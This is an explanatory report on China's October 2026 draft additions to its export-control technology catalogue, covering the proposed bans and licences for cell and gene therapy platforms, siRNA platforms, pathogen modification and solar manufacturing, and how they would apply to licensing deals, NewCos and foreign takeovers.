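# China's October 2026 draft export controls on biomedical and solar technologies

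## What did China propose in October 2026, and what is the catalogue?

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export is a public list of technologies that companies may not transfer abroad, or may transfer only with a licence. The Ministry of Commerce (商务部, MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology maintain it. On 16 October 2026 the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies: 23 in artificial intelligence, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine.

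The proposal, Announcement No. 48 of 2026, places the five biomedical technologies in three areas (MOFCOM, 2026): cell and gene therapy, which treats patients with modified living cells or with genetic material that changes how their cells work; small nucleic acid drugs, which are made of short strands of RNA or DNA; and pathogenic microorganisms. The twelve solar technologies belong to successive stages of manufacturing, in which factories refine polysilicon (the very pure silicon used to make most solar wafers), make the wafers, and turn them into cells.

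The ministries would ban the export of 14 of the 40 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. A MOFCOM spokesperson gave these figures in answers to reporters, which the state news site Xinhuanet (新华网) reprinted as *MOFCOM Spokesperson Answers Questions on Revising the Catalogue* (2026). The spokesperson said the proposed bans include proprietary process platforms for cell and gene therapy, which are reusable sets of methods from which a company can develop many products. They also include production technology for solar modules that use perovskite, a crystal that absorbs light, or that stack several light-absorbing layers. The technologies that would need a licence include engineering technology for polysilicon lines with a capacity of at least 30,000 tonnes a year.

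From 16 October to 15 November 2026, anyone could comment by email, fax or letter on the choice of technologies, the technical thresholds, the controls, and the proposed exemptions and simplified licences. The bans and licence requirements do not take effect until the ministries issue a final list. However, exporters must register a transfer of any of the 40 technologies with MOFCOM before making it, a requirement that took effect immediately.

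### How the catalogue works

The catalogue is based on Article 20 of the Foreign Trade Law, which, as the spokesperson cited it, empowers the foreign trade ministry to draw up, adjust and publish the list together with other departments. More detailed rules are in the Regulations on the Administration of Technology Import and Export. These define a technology export as a transfer of technology from inside China to a recipient abroad through trade, investment, or economic and technological cooperation, according to a MOFCOM statement translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* (2025). A company can therefore export technology by selling a patent abroad or teaching a foreign factory a process, without sending any goods through customs.

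The same statement sets out how the regulations treat each class of technology:

- Companies may not export a prohibited technology.
- Companies need a licence before they export a restricted technology.
- Companies may freely export a technology that is not in the catalogue, but they must register the contract.

MOFCOM's *Announcement on Publishing the Catalogue* (2023) contains the last complete edition. The prohibited list includes the core of aircraft gas turbines, the making of rare-earth magnets, and the recipe for Xuan paper, the traditional paper of Chinese calligraphy. The restricted list includes the hand-rearing of giant pandas.

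Every entry has a code, a name and a set of "control points". The code for the ban on certain human gene editing, for example, is 237301J, where 23 stands for the year 2023, 73 for the research industry, 01 for the first entry in that industry, and J for *jinzhi*, "prohibited". Codes for restricted entries end in X, for *xianzhi*. The name gives only a general class of technology. The control points define the scope, often with a threshold such as a temperature, size or capacity, and technology outside the controlled range can still be exported freely. Two drafts with the same entry name can therefore have very different effects.

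The 2023 edition also states the grounds for listing a technology: national security, the public interest or public morality; the protection of human, animal or plant health and of the environment; other requirements of Chinese law; and China's treaty obligations. Apart from the verb, the wording is the same for prohibited and restricted technologies, so an exporter cannot use these criteria to predict whether the ministries will ban a technology's export or require a licence for it.

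The spokesperson said the controls do not cover products manufactured with the 40 technologies. A Chinese company could keep shipping solar panels or doses of a drug to foreign buyers even if it could not hand over the process for making them. For solar, however, MOFCOM's announcement extends the controls to "key and core equipment" that carries a listed technology, so they cover some of the machines in a solar factory but not the panels.

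### The separate controls on dual-use items

China also restricts exports under its Export Control Law, which covers dual-use items, meaning goods and technologies with both civilian and military uses. *On the Entry into Force of China's List of Export-Prohibited and Export-Restricted Technologies* (2023), by the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC, explains that China's controls on gallium, germanium and graphite rest mainly on that law and have a security purpose, while the catalogue comes under ordinary trade law. China created the catalogue when it joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001 and accepted open trade as the general rule. The catalogue listed the technologies whose export China kept the right to refuse.

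According to CISTEC, the catalogue at first covered general technologies that had no bearing on security. In 2020, the ministries added many advanced technologies that did, and the 2023 revision went further. The catalogue now overlaps with the export control system for dual-use technology. MOFCOM's 2023 announcement refers dual-use technology to that system, and MOFCOM's *Announcement on Adjusting the Catalogue* (2025) repeats the provision.

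The 2023 catalogue, for example, bans the export of technology for separating rare earths and making rare-earth magnets. MOFCOM's *Decision on Export Controls on Rare-Earth-Related Technologies* (2025) imposed a licence requirement on much the same technology under the Export Control Law. Exporters therefore have to check several lists. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translated the catalogue, counts it as one of three major documents of Chinese export control. The other two are dual-use lists.

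Announcement No. 48 cites only the Foreign Trade Law and the technology regulations. The solar and biomedical proposals are therefore additions to the catalogue, and the ministries have not presented them as dual-use controls.

### Revisions since 2001

The ministries first issued the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and 2025. It has covered medicine for most of that time. The journalist Zou (邹, 2026) recounts in *Cell and Gene Therapy and Small Nucleic Acid Drugs Meet New Export Rules* that the 2008 edition already had a section on pharmaceutical manufacturing, which included the preparation of traditional Chinese medicines, the chemical synthesis of drugs and the production of biotechnology drugs. MOFCOM's *Adjustments to the Catalogue* (2020) removed some of those controls, deleting the bans on exporting production technology for synthetic caffeine, vitamin B2 and chemically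 synthesised drugs.

In 2023 the ministries added a ban under the heading "cell cloning and gene editing technology for human use". The ban is narrower than its heading, because its single control point concerns the editing of human embryos, eggs and sperm, where the technique is ethically disputed and could cause serious harm. Most gene therapy alters other cells of the body, so this entry does not cover it.

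Cell and gene therapy and small nucleic acid drugs are new to the catalogue in the 2026 biomedical proposals. Zou also describes the third area, pathogens, as new, but this is less accurate because the 2023 edition already restricts the export of biologically hazardous strains, wild or genetically engineered, and of the methods for selecting them. The larger change for pathogens is the proposed move from requiring an export licence to banning export.

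The July 2025 revision is the nearest precedent for the solar proposals. In it, the ministries put the preparation of battery cathode materials, including lithium iron phosphate, on the restricted list and added several methods of extracting lithium. They justified the cathode entry by the technology's growing use in "sensitive" fields. Cathode preparation is a mass-market clean-energy process, and the ministries required a licence to export it rather than banning its export. They also removed three entries on traditional architecture and building technology.

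The 2026 proposal is large by comparison. In 2023 the ministries cut the catalogue from 164 entries to 134 (24 prohibited and 110 restricted), according to Xinhua's *China revises catalogue of technologies subject to export bans, restrictions* (2023). The 2025 changes brought the total to 132. If each of the 40 proposed technologies got its own entry, the catalogue would grow to 172 entries, more than it had before the 2023 cut, and the prohibited list would grow from 23 to 37. The final count could be lower, because the ministries sometimes add a new technology to an existing entry, as they did with lithium extraction.

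### What happened to the 2022 solar proposal

The ministries have tried to control solar technology before. MOFCOM's *Notice Inviting Public Comment on the Revision of the Catalogue* (30 December 2022) contained a draft that listed "photovoltaic wafer preparation technology" as item 31 on the restricted list. Its control points were large wafers, black silicon (silicon with a surface treated to reflect very little light) and highly efficient processes for casting ingots. None had a numerical threshold.

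In February 2023, after the comment period had closed, MOFCOM spokeswoman Shu Jueting said the ministry had received feedback on the solar entries, among others (Zhong, 2023, *China revising prohibited and restricted export technologies*). The final catalogue, issued on 21 December 2023, has no entry for solar wafers, and the 2025 revision did not restore one.

The ministries had planned seven new entries in that draft. The final catalogue has four entries with a 2023 code. All four have a counterpart in the draft, but only the one on crop breeding kept its control points unchanged.

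| Technology | Draft, December 2022 | Final catalogue, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar wafers | Restricted: large wafers, black silicon, efficient ingot casting | No entry |
| Human cloning and gene editing | Prohibited: cloning from body cells, and gene editing for human use, including CRISPR | Prohibited: only certain editing of embryos, eggs and sperm |
| Laser ranging (lidar) | Restricted: vehicle-mounted systems in general | Restricted: systems that meet any one of six performance figures, such as a range above 2 km |
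| Bulk cargo handling | Restricted: wagon tipplers, large conveyors, large ship loaders and unloaders | Restricted: four-wagon tipplers, and loaders and unloaders above a stated hourly capacity |
| Crop hybrid breeding | Restricted | Restricted, with the same control points |

The gene-editing entry matters most for the present proposal. Its 2022 draft would have banned the export of the basic tools of gene therapy, but the ministries removed nearly all of that content while keeping the heading.

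*Changing with the Times*, by Duan, Lu and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun (段, 鲁, 2024), says that the ministries took account of industry opinion when they narrowed or refined some of the new entries on advanced technology, and that solar and biomedical companies were among those that benefited from the revision. It is reasonable to infer that objections from the solar industry led to the removal of the wafer entry, but the public record shows only that the ministry received comments and that the entry was then removed.

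A draft can therefore lose an entire entry before it becomes final, but this does not always happen. The ministries proposed a revision on 2 January 2025, and its main elements (battery cathodes, lithium and gallium) remained in the final list of 15 July.

There are some reasons to expect the 2026 draft to survive consultation better than the 2022 draft did. The spokesperson said that most of the new entries have specific technical thresholds and that the ministries had consulted research institutes, industry associations and leading companies before publication. The consultation is also run by a different office, MOFCOM's Bureau of Security and Control, rather than the department of trade in services, which ran the one in 2022. But the ministries asked for comments on the thresholds themselves, and changing a figure can release a whole group of factories from control while the entry stays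 on the list.

### Status in December 2026

The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. As of 5 December 2026, no final list or amended draft had appeared. The 2023 edition of the catalogue, as amended in July 2025, is still in force. CISTEC's *Current Version of China's List of Export-Prohibited and Export-Restricted Technologies* (2026) translated that version in June.

Announcement No. 48 sets no date for the final list. The 2025 revision took a little over six months from draft to final text, and the 2023 revision took almost twelve. At the same pace, the final list would arrive between late April and early October 2027, though this estimate is based on only two cases.

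## Which biomedical technologies are on the draft list?

The ministries propose banning exports of three biomedical technologies and requiring a licence for two more, as Caixin (财新网, 2026) reported in *Draft Export-Ban List Adds Some Biomedical Technologies*. The exact wording is in an annex to Announcement No. 48. The MOFCOM spokesperson named two of the five entries, and Yicai Global (2026) summarised all five in *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

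| Technology | Proposed control | Limited to "proprietary" technology? |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic modification of pathogens and enhancement of their traits | Export ban | Not in Yicai Global's summary |
| Process platforms for cell and gene therapy | Ban on transferring ownership abroad | Yes |
| Process platforms for siRNA drugs | Ban on transferring ownership abroad | Yes |
| Discovery and validation of new targets for "universal" cell and gene therapy | Licence | Yes |
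| Discovery and validation of new targets for siRNA drugs | Licence | Yes |

Neither the spokesperson nor Yicai Global gave a numerical threshold for any of the biomedical entries. Their scope seems to depend on words such as "platform", "proprietary" and "new", rather than on something measurable like the capacity of a polysilicon line. Those words could cover different things depending on how companies develop and make the treatments.

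### How cell and gene therapies work

The best-known cell therapy is CAR-T, which directs T cells, a kind of white blood cell, against cancer. CAR stands for chimeric antigen receptor, an artificial protein on the surface of the T cell. Its outer part binds to a chosen molecule on a cancer cell, and its inner part then activates the T cell to kill the cancer cell.

Most manufacturers start from the patient's own cells:

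1. Clinic staff pass the patient's blood through a machine that keeps the white cells and returns the rest.
2. The manufacturer separates out the T cells and activates them so that they will divide.
3. Technicians add the gene for the receptor, usually with a virus that engineers have altered so that it can carry a gene into a cell but cannot multiply.
4. The modified cells grow in culture until there are enough for a dose.
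5. The manufacturer tests the batch for contamination and for the share of cells that have the receptor, then freezes it and ships it to the hospital.
6. Doctors give the patient a short course of chemotherapy, which makes room for the new cells, and infuse them.

The whole process takes weeks, and each batch treats one person. One such product is ciltacabtagene autoleucel, which the Chinese company Legend Biotech developed with Janssen. It treats multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, by recognising a protein called BCMA on the cancer cells. Zou describes it as the first cell or gene therapy from China to receive approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

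A "universal" or off-the-shelf therapy starts from a healthy donor's cells instead. One donation can supply many patients, and a hospital can store frozen doses rather than wait for a batch. Wang, Zhang and Li (王, 张, 李, 2023), in *Development Strategies and Clinical Research Progress of Universal CAR-T Cell Drugs*, write that such products could reach more patients but face higher technical barriers. By December 2022, the FDA had approved six CAR-T products and the Chinese regulator two, all made from patients' own cells.

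The main barriers are immune reactions. Donor T cells can attack the patient's tissues, a dangerous condition called graft-versus-host disease, and the patient's immune system can destroy the donor cells before they work. Developers usually address the first problem by removing the gene for the T cell's natural receptor, which leaves only the artificial one. For the second, they remove some of the surface molecules that the body uses to recognise foreign cells. But the immune system's natural killer cells attack cells that lack those molecules, so a further edit is often needed to protect the donor cells. A universal product therefore requires much more gene editing than one made from the patient's own cells, and every edit adds a risk of changing the wrong part of the genome.

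Gene therapy in the narrower sense corrects or replaces a gene that causes disease. Doctors can inject a harmless virus that carries a working copy of the gene, or they can remove cells, have them edited in a laboratory and return them to the body. The Chinese company CorrectSequence (正序生物), one of Zou's examples, uses base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands. The company has reported clinical progress in treating thalassaemia, an inherited disorder in which the blood has too little working haemoglobin.

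A textbook chapter from Tsinghua University Press, *Overview of Cell and Gene Therapy Products*, counts dozens of these products on the market worldwide and thousands of clinical trials. It says the field's persistent difficulties are complicated production, difficult delivery, small and scattered groups of patients, and very high cost. A company that solves production and delivery for one product can often reuse the solution in the next.

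### How siRNA drugs work

A cell makes a protein by copying the gene from DNA into messenger RNA, then using the messenger as a template. Small interfering RNA (siRNA) acts between these two steps. It is a short double strand, about 21 letters long, and chemists choose its sequence to match part of the messenger they want to remove. Inside the cell, a group of proteins called the RNA-induced silencing complex takes up the siRNA, discards one strand and keeps the other as a guide. The guide pairs with any messenger that has the matching sequence, and the complex cuts that messenger in two, so the cell makes less of the protein.

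The complex can cut one messenger RNA after another, so the effect of a single dose can last for months. It eventually wears off because the gene has not changed.

*RNA Drugs Enter the Multi-Target Era*, from the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网, 2026), attributes the success of the early RNA drugs to the simplicity of using one siRNA for one gene. Researchers could deliver a sequence, watch a single protein change and judge whether the disease improved.

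Choosing a sequence is comparatively easy, because the messenger's sequence limits the options and software can rank them. Keeping the RNA intact and getting it into the right cells is much harder. Enzymes in the blood break down unmodified RNA within minutes, and the immune system can mistake it for a virus. Chemists therefore alter its building blocks, for example by replacing a hydroxyl group on some of the sugars with fluorine, or an oxygen atom in some of the links with sulphur. Too few changes leave the RNA fragile, and too many prevent the silencing complex from using it. A pattern of changes that avoids both problems often works for many different sequences, which makes it one of a company's most valuable assets.

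The drug must then get inside cells, but an siRNA molecule is too large and too strongly charged to cross a cell membrane unaided. Patisiran, the first siRNA drug to reach the market, travels in a lipid nanoparticle, a tiny fatty droplet that collects in the liver. Many later siRNA drugs have a sugar called GalNAc attached, which binds to a receptor abundant on liver cells, and the cells then take in the whole molecule. But most of the drug stays trapped in the compartments that carried it into the cell, and only a little reaches the messenger RNA.

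Other organs have been harder to reach than the liver. Zhu Haidan, a healthcare analyst at Frost & Sullivan whom Zou interviewed, expects Chinese companies to strengthen their position if they can solve delivery to more tissues. Some developers avoid part of the problem by treating a tissue directly. STP705, from Sirnaomics, carries two siRNAs in one nanoparticle and silences two genes, TGF-β1 and COX-2, in skin cancers. A related product, STP707, uses the same approach against solid tumours but is delivered through the bloodstream. Huxiu notes that each extra target complicates safety, delivery, manufacturing and the interpretation of trials.

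The two entries in this field may cover more than siRNA. MOFCOM's announcement uses the term "small nucleic acid drugs" (小核酸药), which also includes antisense drugs, single strands that bind to a messenger RNA and block or alter it. In this field, Yicai Global and Liu's *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (2026) mention only siRNA. The entries may well be narrower than the heading, as the 2023 gene-editing entry was. If they aren't, companies with antisense platforms would face the same controls.

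Messenger RNA drugs have strands far too long to count as small nucleic acids, but Huxiu describes companies testing RNA treatments intended to make a patient's own body produce CAR-T cells. The ministries could reasonably class such a treatment as cell and gene therapy, even though it is made more like an RNA vaccine.

### What a platform contains

Kang Zisheng, a managing director at Haoyue Capital, told Zou that a platform is like a hen and a single drug candidate like an egg. A company that owns a platform can often get a new candidate by changing the target, without rebuilding everything else. The Chinese company Gracell, for example, had both a manufacturing platform, FasTCAR, and a CAR-T candidate, GC012F.

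The main parts differ between the two fields:

| Part | Cell and gene therapy | siRNA drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Receptor designs, gene-editing enzymes and the guides that direct them | Rules for choosing sequences that silence one gene and few others |
| Carrier | Viral vectors, lipid nanoparticles | Lipid nanoparticles, attached sugars or antibodies |
| Manufacture | Selecting, activating, growing and freezing cells; producing vectors | Synthesis, chemical modification and purification |
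| Data | Batch records, tests of purity and potency | Stability, dosing and toxicity results for earlier sequences |

The ministries' term is "technology and process platform" (技术工艺平台). *Gongyi*, the word for process, usually means a manufacturing method, so the ban probably covers factory know-how as well as patents. That know-how matters a great deal in cell therapy. The Chinese drug regulator's *Technical Guidelines for the Research and Evaluation of Cell Therapy Products* attribute much of a product's risk to the source of the cells, the production process and the control of contamination at every stage. Two factories can put the same receptor into T cells and get products that differ in safety and strength. A buyer with the patent but without the batch records might need years to match the original product.

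The parts of a platform can also come from different owners. A company may license its editing enzyme from an American university, buy its vectors from a contractor and develop only the cell processing itself. China's drug regulator, the NMPA, already treats some of these parts separately. It has a guideline with specific requirements for the design, preparation and quality control of the systems that modify cells' genes (NMPA, 2022).

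The ban applies only to platforms with *zizhu zhishi chanquan* (自主知识产权), literally "independent intellectual property" and usually translated as "proprietary". The phrase normally means that a Chinese company or institute holds the rights itself, but it does not specify how much of a platform the company must own. Shao Liming, a professor of pharmacy at Fudan University, told Zou that Chinese companies are strong in the processes that bring a therapy to the clinic, but are still catching up or only level with the leaders in original tools such as new editing enzymes and vectors. If a company must own every essential part, the ban could miss many of the best Chinese platforms. If owning the manufacturing process is enough, the ban would cover most of them, including some that rely on foreign patents. The second reading fits the words "process platform" better, but it does not settle whether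 the ban covers a platform that a Chinese company owns jointly with a foreign partner.

It can also be hard to distinguish a "platform" from the technology for a single product. A foreign company that makes one CAR-T product needs that product's vector, cell-processing method and tests, and the Chinese developer may use all of them in its other products. The technology transferred for one product can therefore be almost identical to that transferred in the sale of a platform. The difference is who owns the methods afterwards, so the ministries wrote the ban to cover transfers of ownership but not licences or contract manufacturing.

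### Finding a target and making a drug

The two licence entries concern earlier work. A target is the molecule in the body that a drug acts on. For CAR-T it is usually a protein on the surface of diseased cells, and for siRNA it is a messenger RNA.

Researchers discover targets by looking for molecules that diseased cells have or need and healthy cells do not. They may compare diseased and healthy tissue directly, or switch off thousands of genes, one in each cell of a large culture, and sequence the surviving cells to learn which genes mattered for survival. Many of the resulting candidates are false leads. Validation, which is slower, tests whether a candidate drives or marks the disease. Researchers block it in several cell and animal models, check whether the disease responds, and look for the same molecule in the heart, brain and other organs where attacking it could kill the patient.

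This work gives a company knowledge, which it still has to turn into a medicine by designing a receptor or an siRNA, finding a dose, setting up production and running clinical trials. Several companies can also make different drugs for the same target. BCMA, for example, has been a target for antibody drugs and for CAR-T products from several developers.

According to Xinhuanet, the spokesperson gave the cell and gene therapy entry's name as technology for discovering and validating "brand-new" (全新) targets for "universal" (通用型) cell and gene therapy. Yicai Global's summary leaves out "universal", which makes the entry sound much broader. On the literal wording, a company that looks for targets only for therapies made from patients' own cells would not need a licence.

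The limit is hard to apply in practice because a cancer protein such as BCMA can be the target of a CAR-T product made from either the patient's cells or a donor's, so a company could describe the same research as either kind. The limit would make more sense if "target" also included the genes that developers edit so that donor cells survive in another person's body, since that work is specific to universal therapies. The ministries may have intended this, but neither Xinhuanet nor Yicai Global reports a definition of "target".

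"Brand-new" could mean that no company has an approved drug for the target, that nobody has tested one in patients, or that no scientist has published the target. A target might stay new for ten years or more under the first reading, but only until a journal article appeared under the last. The difference is large for university laboratories, which normally publish their targets. The announcement expressly excludes artificial intelligence technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers, but it has no such exclusion for biomedicine. This does not mean that the ministries intend to require licences for journal articles, since the entry covers the technology for finding and validating targets and does not plainly cover a target's name. However, a detailed methods section can disclose a good part of that technology.

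### The pathogen entry

The remaining ban covers technology for genetically modifying pathogenic microorganisms and enhancing their traits. It is the only one of the five entries that does not concern a commercial kind of medicine, and the ministries gave a different reason for it. The spokesperson said such technology directly affects human health and national biosecurity, and a ban would protect China and people everywhere. The Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻, 2026) published the statement in *Ministries Propose Export Controls on Five More Biomedical Technologies*.

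A pathogen with new or stronger traits could escape from a laboratory by accident, or someone could release it on purpose, and either could harm people far away. A ban only on selling ownership of the technology would do little to prevent this, because a foreign laboratory licensed to use it could have the same accident. Consistent with this, Yicai Global reports that the exception for licensing and contract work applies to the two kinds of therapy platform but not to pathogens. Liu's summary groups all three bans under foreign acquisitions, which fits the therapy platforms but probably understates the pathogen ban.

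Zhu drew the same distinction in her interview with Zou, saying that the pathogen entry mainly addresses the spread of high-risk technology, while the platform entries protect industrial interests. She expects that research institutes will have to review the content of their international projects and the technical material they hand over.

How many projects this affects depends on how the ministries interpret the word "and" in the entry. Vaccine developers sometimes genetically modify a pathogen to weaken it, without enhancing it. A method for producing a weakened vaccine strain could be banned if the entry covers modification and enhancement separately, but not if it covers modification only where it enhances a pathogen. Zhu's description of the entry as aimed at "specific high-risk" technologies and the spokesperson's emphasis on safety both suggest the second, narrower reading. Finished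 vaccines are unaffected under either reading because the controls do not apply to products. Zhu's example of Chinese success in this field is a hepatitis E vaccine, of which China had exported 149,000 doses by the end of 2025.

The term "pathogenic microorganism" could also affect cell and gene therapy. Many viral vectors used to make CAR-T cells are derived from HIV, but engineers have removed the genes the virus needs to multiply and cause disease. These vectors are no longer pathogens in any practical sense, and it would be odd for the ministries to let a company license a CAR-T platform but ban the export of its main component. Explicitly excluding vectors that cannot multiply would remove the doubt.

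## When does a biotech deal count as a banned transfer of ownership?

An export ban in the catalogue normally stops licences as well as sales, because licensing a patent abroad counts as exporting technology, just as selling it does. Announcement No. 48 lists both among the exports that companies must now register. The proposed bans on cell and gene therapy platforms and siRNA platforms are narrower and cover only transfers of ownership. According to Xinhuanet, the MOFCOM spokesperson said that a company could still license its platform to a foreign user, or use it to do contract research and manufacturing for a foreign client.

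The two target-discovery entries are on the restricted list, so the ministries would not ban even an outright sale, but the seller would need an ordinary export licence, which the ministries can refuse. A company that only licensed the technology abroad would qualify for an automatic licence. The spokesperson did not describe how automatic licences would work for medicine. For AI, the spokesperson said that these licences and similar measures would let companies export more or less as soon as they reported a deal.

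| Technology | Selling ownership abroad | Licensing to a foreign user | Contract work for a foreign client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell and gene therapy platforms, siRNA platforms | Banned | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |
| Target discovery and validation | Ordinary licence | Automatic licence | Spokesperson gave no rule |
| Pathogen modification and enhancement | Banned | Probably banned | Probably banned |

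The gap in the table may not matter much, because the entries cover search methods, and a contractor that looks for drug targets usually keeps its methods and gives its client the results.

Hu Haitao, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Microbiology, told The Paper that the policy aims to prevent "uprooting" transfers (拔根式转让), in which ownership of the underlying technology leaves China. He said it does not ban companies from licensing individual drugs abroad or developing them with foreign partners.

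Few recent deals have transferred ownership. Huxiu's *The Reach of the "Manus Effect"* (2026), a commentary by a pseudonymous WeChat author, cites a count of 121 deals in which mainland Chinese companies transferred drug rights abroad between 1 January and 1 July 2026. Of these, about five transferred ownership and about two concerned target discovery or validation. CFi.CN's *New Rules on Biomedical Technology Exports* (2026) says brokers' reports give the same totals for the first seven months of the year.

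The commentary's estimate that the draft would affect about 4% of deals is probably too high for the platform bans. The 121 deals do not seem to be limited to the listed fields, and a company can transfer ownership of a single drug without selling a platform. But the count may leave out foreign takeovers of whole companies, which are among the hardest deals to classify.

### Do the announcement and the spokesperson disagree?

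The ministries' announcement and the spokesperson's answers describe the exemption for licensing differently. In the announcement, the ministries offer "automatic licences and other facilitation measures" for licensing that does not transfer ownership, without distinguishing platforms from target discovery. This wording suggests that a company would need an automatic licence before licensing a platform abroad, but the spokesperson said it would not need an export licence.

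The structure of the catalogue resolves most of the conflict. Both platform entries are on the prohibited list, so the ministries cannot grant any licence for an export that the ban covers. They can allow platform licensing only by excluding it from the ban, as the spokesperson said they would. The automatic licence must therefore be for target discovery, the only biomedical technology among the proposed restricted entries. The phrase "other facilitation measures" is vague enough to include the exclusion for platforms.

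Zou quotes a fuller version of the platform exemption, which covers licensing, contract research, contract production and other cases "that do not transfer ownership abroad". That phrase is not in the spokesperson's answer and probably comes from the annex to the announcement, which contains policy notes as well as the list of technologies. If so, the annex is consistent with the spokesperson's answer, and the sentence in the announcement is a loose summary of two separate rules.

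The longer wording would also make ownership the test for every kind of deal, with licensing and contract work as examples. A research collaboration that was neither licensing nor contract work would then be exempt if the platform stayed Chinese-owned, but calling a contract a licence would not exempt it if it transferred ownership in practice.

To get an automatic licence, a company has to submit the deal to MOFCOM, and officials can then question it. An excluded deal would not need that step, but the company would probably still have to register the contract, as it must for technology that is not in the catalogue.

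### Health emergencies, humanitarian relief and joint research

The spokesperson also promised automatic licences for exports of restricted technology in three other situations: public health emergencies, humanitarian relief, and joint research that uses foreign resources. In the biomedical part of the draft, these licences can apply only to target discovery and validation.

A company that licenses this technology abroad would get an automatic licence anyway, so the extra exemptions matter mainly when the Chinese side transfers ownership. For example, a Chinese institute might assign its share of a new screening method to a foreign hospital that is its partner in a joint study. The institute could presumably get an automatic licence if the study required the transfer.

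The spokesperson did not define "using foreign resources" (利用境外资源). The phrase clearly covers a Chinese company that uses a foreign laboratory or recruits patients abroad. It is less clear whether it covers a project that a foreign drug company leads and pays for.

None of these exemptions applies to banned technology. This makes little difference for the therapy platforms, whose owners could license them abroad in an emergency without one. It could matter for pathogens, because in an epidemic a Chinese laboratory with a banned method for modifying the virus could not use the emergency exemption to share the method with a foreign vaccine developer.

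### Five deals

The table applies the rule to five kinds of deal, assuming that the final list keeps the exemptions as the spokesperson described them.

| Deal | What the foreign party gets | Likely result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for one drug candidate (Legend and Janssen) | Rights to develop, make and sell one product | Allowed | Stated exemption for licensing |
| NewCo | Licensed rights to one or more candidates | Allowed | Stated exemption for the licence; inference that payment in shares changes nothing |
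| Platform contributed as capital to a foreign company | Ownership of the platform | Banned | Stated ban on transferring ownership, as a lawyer applies it |
| Purchase of the whole company (AstraZeneca and Gracell) | Control of the platform's owner | Probably banned | Inference |
| Exclusive, perpetual, irrevocable platform licence | Use of the platform, perhaps to the exclusion of its owner | Depends on what the owner keeps | Inference |

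Zou reports that Legend kept ownership of the core intellectual property in its multiple myeloma treatment and gave Janssen exclusive rights to develop, manufacture and sell it outside Greater China. Giving Janssen the manufacturing methods does not turn the licence into a sale.

Legend could probably also have sold the candidate outright. Wang Han, a senior partner at the Chinese law firm Huiye (汇业), told Zou that the ban covers transferring ownership of a platform, but not transferring individual candidates or products' overseas rights. The seller would still have to keep the patents and methods it uses across its other products. If one patent protected both the candidate and the platform, the seller could license that patent and sell the rest.

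In a **NewCo** deal, a Chinese company licenses drugs to a newly created foreign company, which develops and sells them, as Yicai Global's *Chinese Drug Licensing Boom Seen Intact* (2026) explains. Zhu Haidan, the Frost & Sullivan analyst, told Zou that the Chinese company usually licenses the overseas rights to one or more drug candidates. It receives cash and shares in the NewCo, so it also profits if the NewCo gains value. Zhu thinks the model remains workable under the draft.

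The published rule supports her view. The Chinese company acquires part of a foreign business and keeps its own platform. If the NewCo's investors later sell it to a large drug company, the buyer gets only the licence. The result would be different if the NewCo also received the platform's patents. The Huxiu commentary predicts higher compliance costs for NewCos in deals involving technology transfers and changes of control.

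American rules could be a larger obstacle for some NewCos. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed restrictions that could prohibit American equity investments and joint ventures involving Chinese biotech companies but would permit licensing, according to China Money Network's *China Biotech Deals Face Uncertainty as Proposed US Curbs Reshape Investment* (2026). The consultancy Arcstone Strategy Group examined 56 China-related drug licensing deals announced since January 2025, each with at least $50 million in cash and equity, and found that at least nine had structures that could face scrutiny under the US proposal. A NewCo with American investors could therefore comply with the Chinese draft and still break the US rules.

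**A platform as capital.** A Chinese company could transfer its technology platform to a foreign company in return for shares, rather than license it. The foreign company would then own the patents and know-how. Wang lists this among the typical forms of ownership transfer.

The ban might apply even if a Chinese company transferred ownership to its own wholly owned foreign subsidiary, because ownership would still move abroad, although the Chinese parent would keep control. For AI, the spokesperson offered easier treatment to companies that deploy restricted models on their own cloud systems abroad, but mentioned no similar rule for a drug company's foreign subsidiaries. A biotech company that wanted to move its patents to an offshore holding company, perhaps before listing its shares abroad, would need to know whether there is such a rule.

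### Does buying an offshore parent transfer the technology?

AstraZeneca announced its purchase of Gracell in December 2023. According to Zou, the price was about $1.2 billion and the deal included Gracell's platform as well as its drug candidate. The final list would presumably not affect a completed purchase, but it could affect similar purchases in the future.

Gracell's listed parent was registered in the Cayman Islands, a common arrangement among Chinese biotech companies that raise money abroad. The buyer in such a deal acquires shares in the parent. If a subsidiary in China owns the patents, the sale doesn't require it to assign them to anyone, but the buyer can then decide how the subsidiary uses the platform.

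The ministries' announcement lists the exports that companies must register. One item is a transfer of technology ownership abroad, and another is a change that makes a foreign entity the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China. The ministries therefore seem to regard a foreign takeover as a possible technology export. But they list it separately from a transfer of ownership, and the reported exemption covers all deals that "do not transfer ownership". On a literal reading, a buyer could argue that the exemption applies because it acquired control of a company and the technology still has the same owner.

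Most commentators assume that this argument would fail. Liu describes the draft as an attempt to block foreign acquisitions of platforms. The brokers whose reports CFi.CN summarised expect it to mainly affect sales of whole platforms and changes of actual control. Kang Zisheng of Haoyue Capital told Zou that companies in these fields could no longer sell themselves to foreign multinationals. But Kang also said they would be unable to license a whole platform abroad, which contradicts the spokesperson, so he may be reading the draft too broadly.

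The better argument for including takeovers is that the ban would otherwise be easy to avoid. A foreign drug company could buy the parent and then have the Chinese subsidiary license the platform to the rest of the group. The licence would be exempt, and the buyer could use the platform without directly acquiring any patents. However, the platform could stay in China after a takeover, with the same laboratory and staff, and transferring its ownership abroad later would still be illegal. The ministries might consider that enough, but this view would not fit well with their decision to require registration of changes of control.

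Even if the ban covers changes of control, its effect on an offshore parent would depend on who controlled the company before the sale. In Chinese company law, an actual controller is whoever can in fact direct a company, whether through shares, contracts or other arrangements. Applied literally, the wording in the announcement would give these results:

- If a founder in China controls the Cayman parent and sells it to a foreign drug company, control passes to a foreign entity.
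- If an American fund already controls the parent and sells it to a European drug company, control passes from one foreign entity to another, and the wording does not clearly cover the sale.
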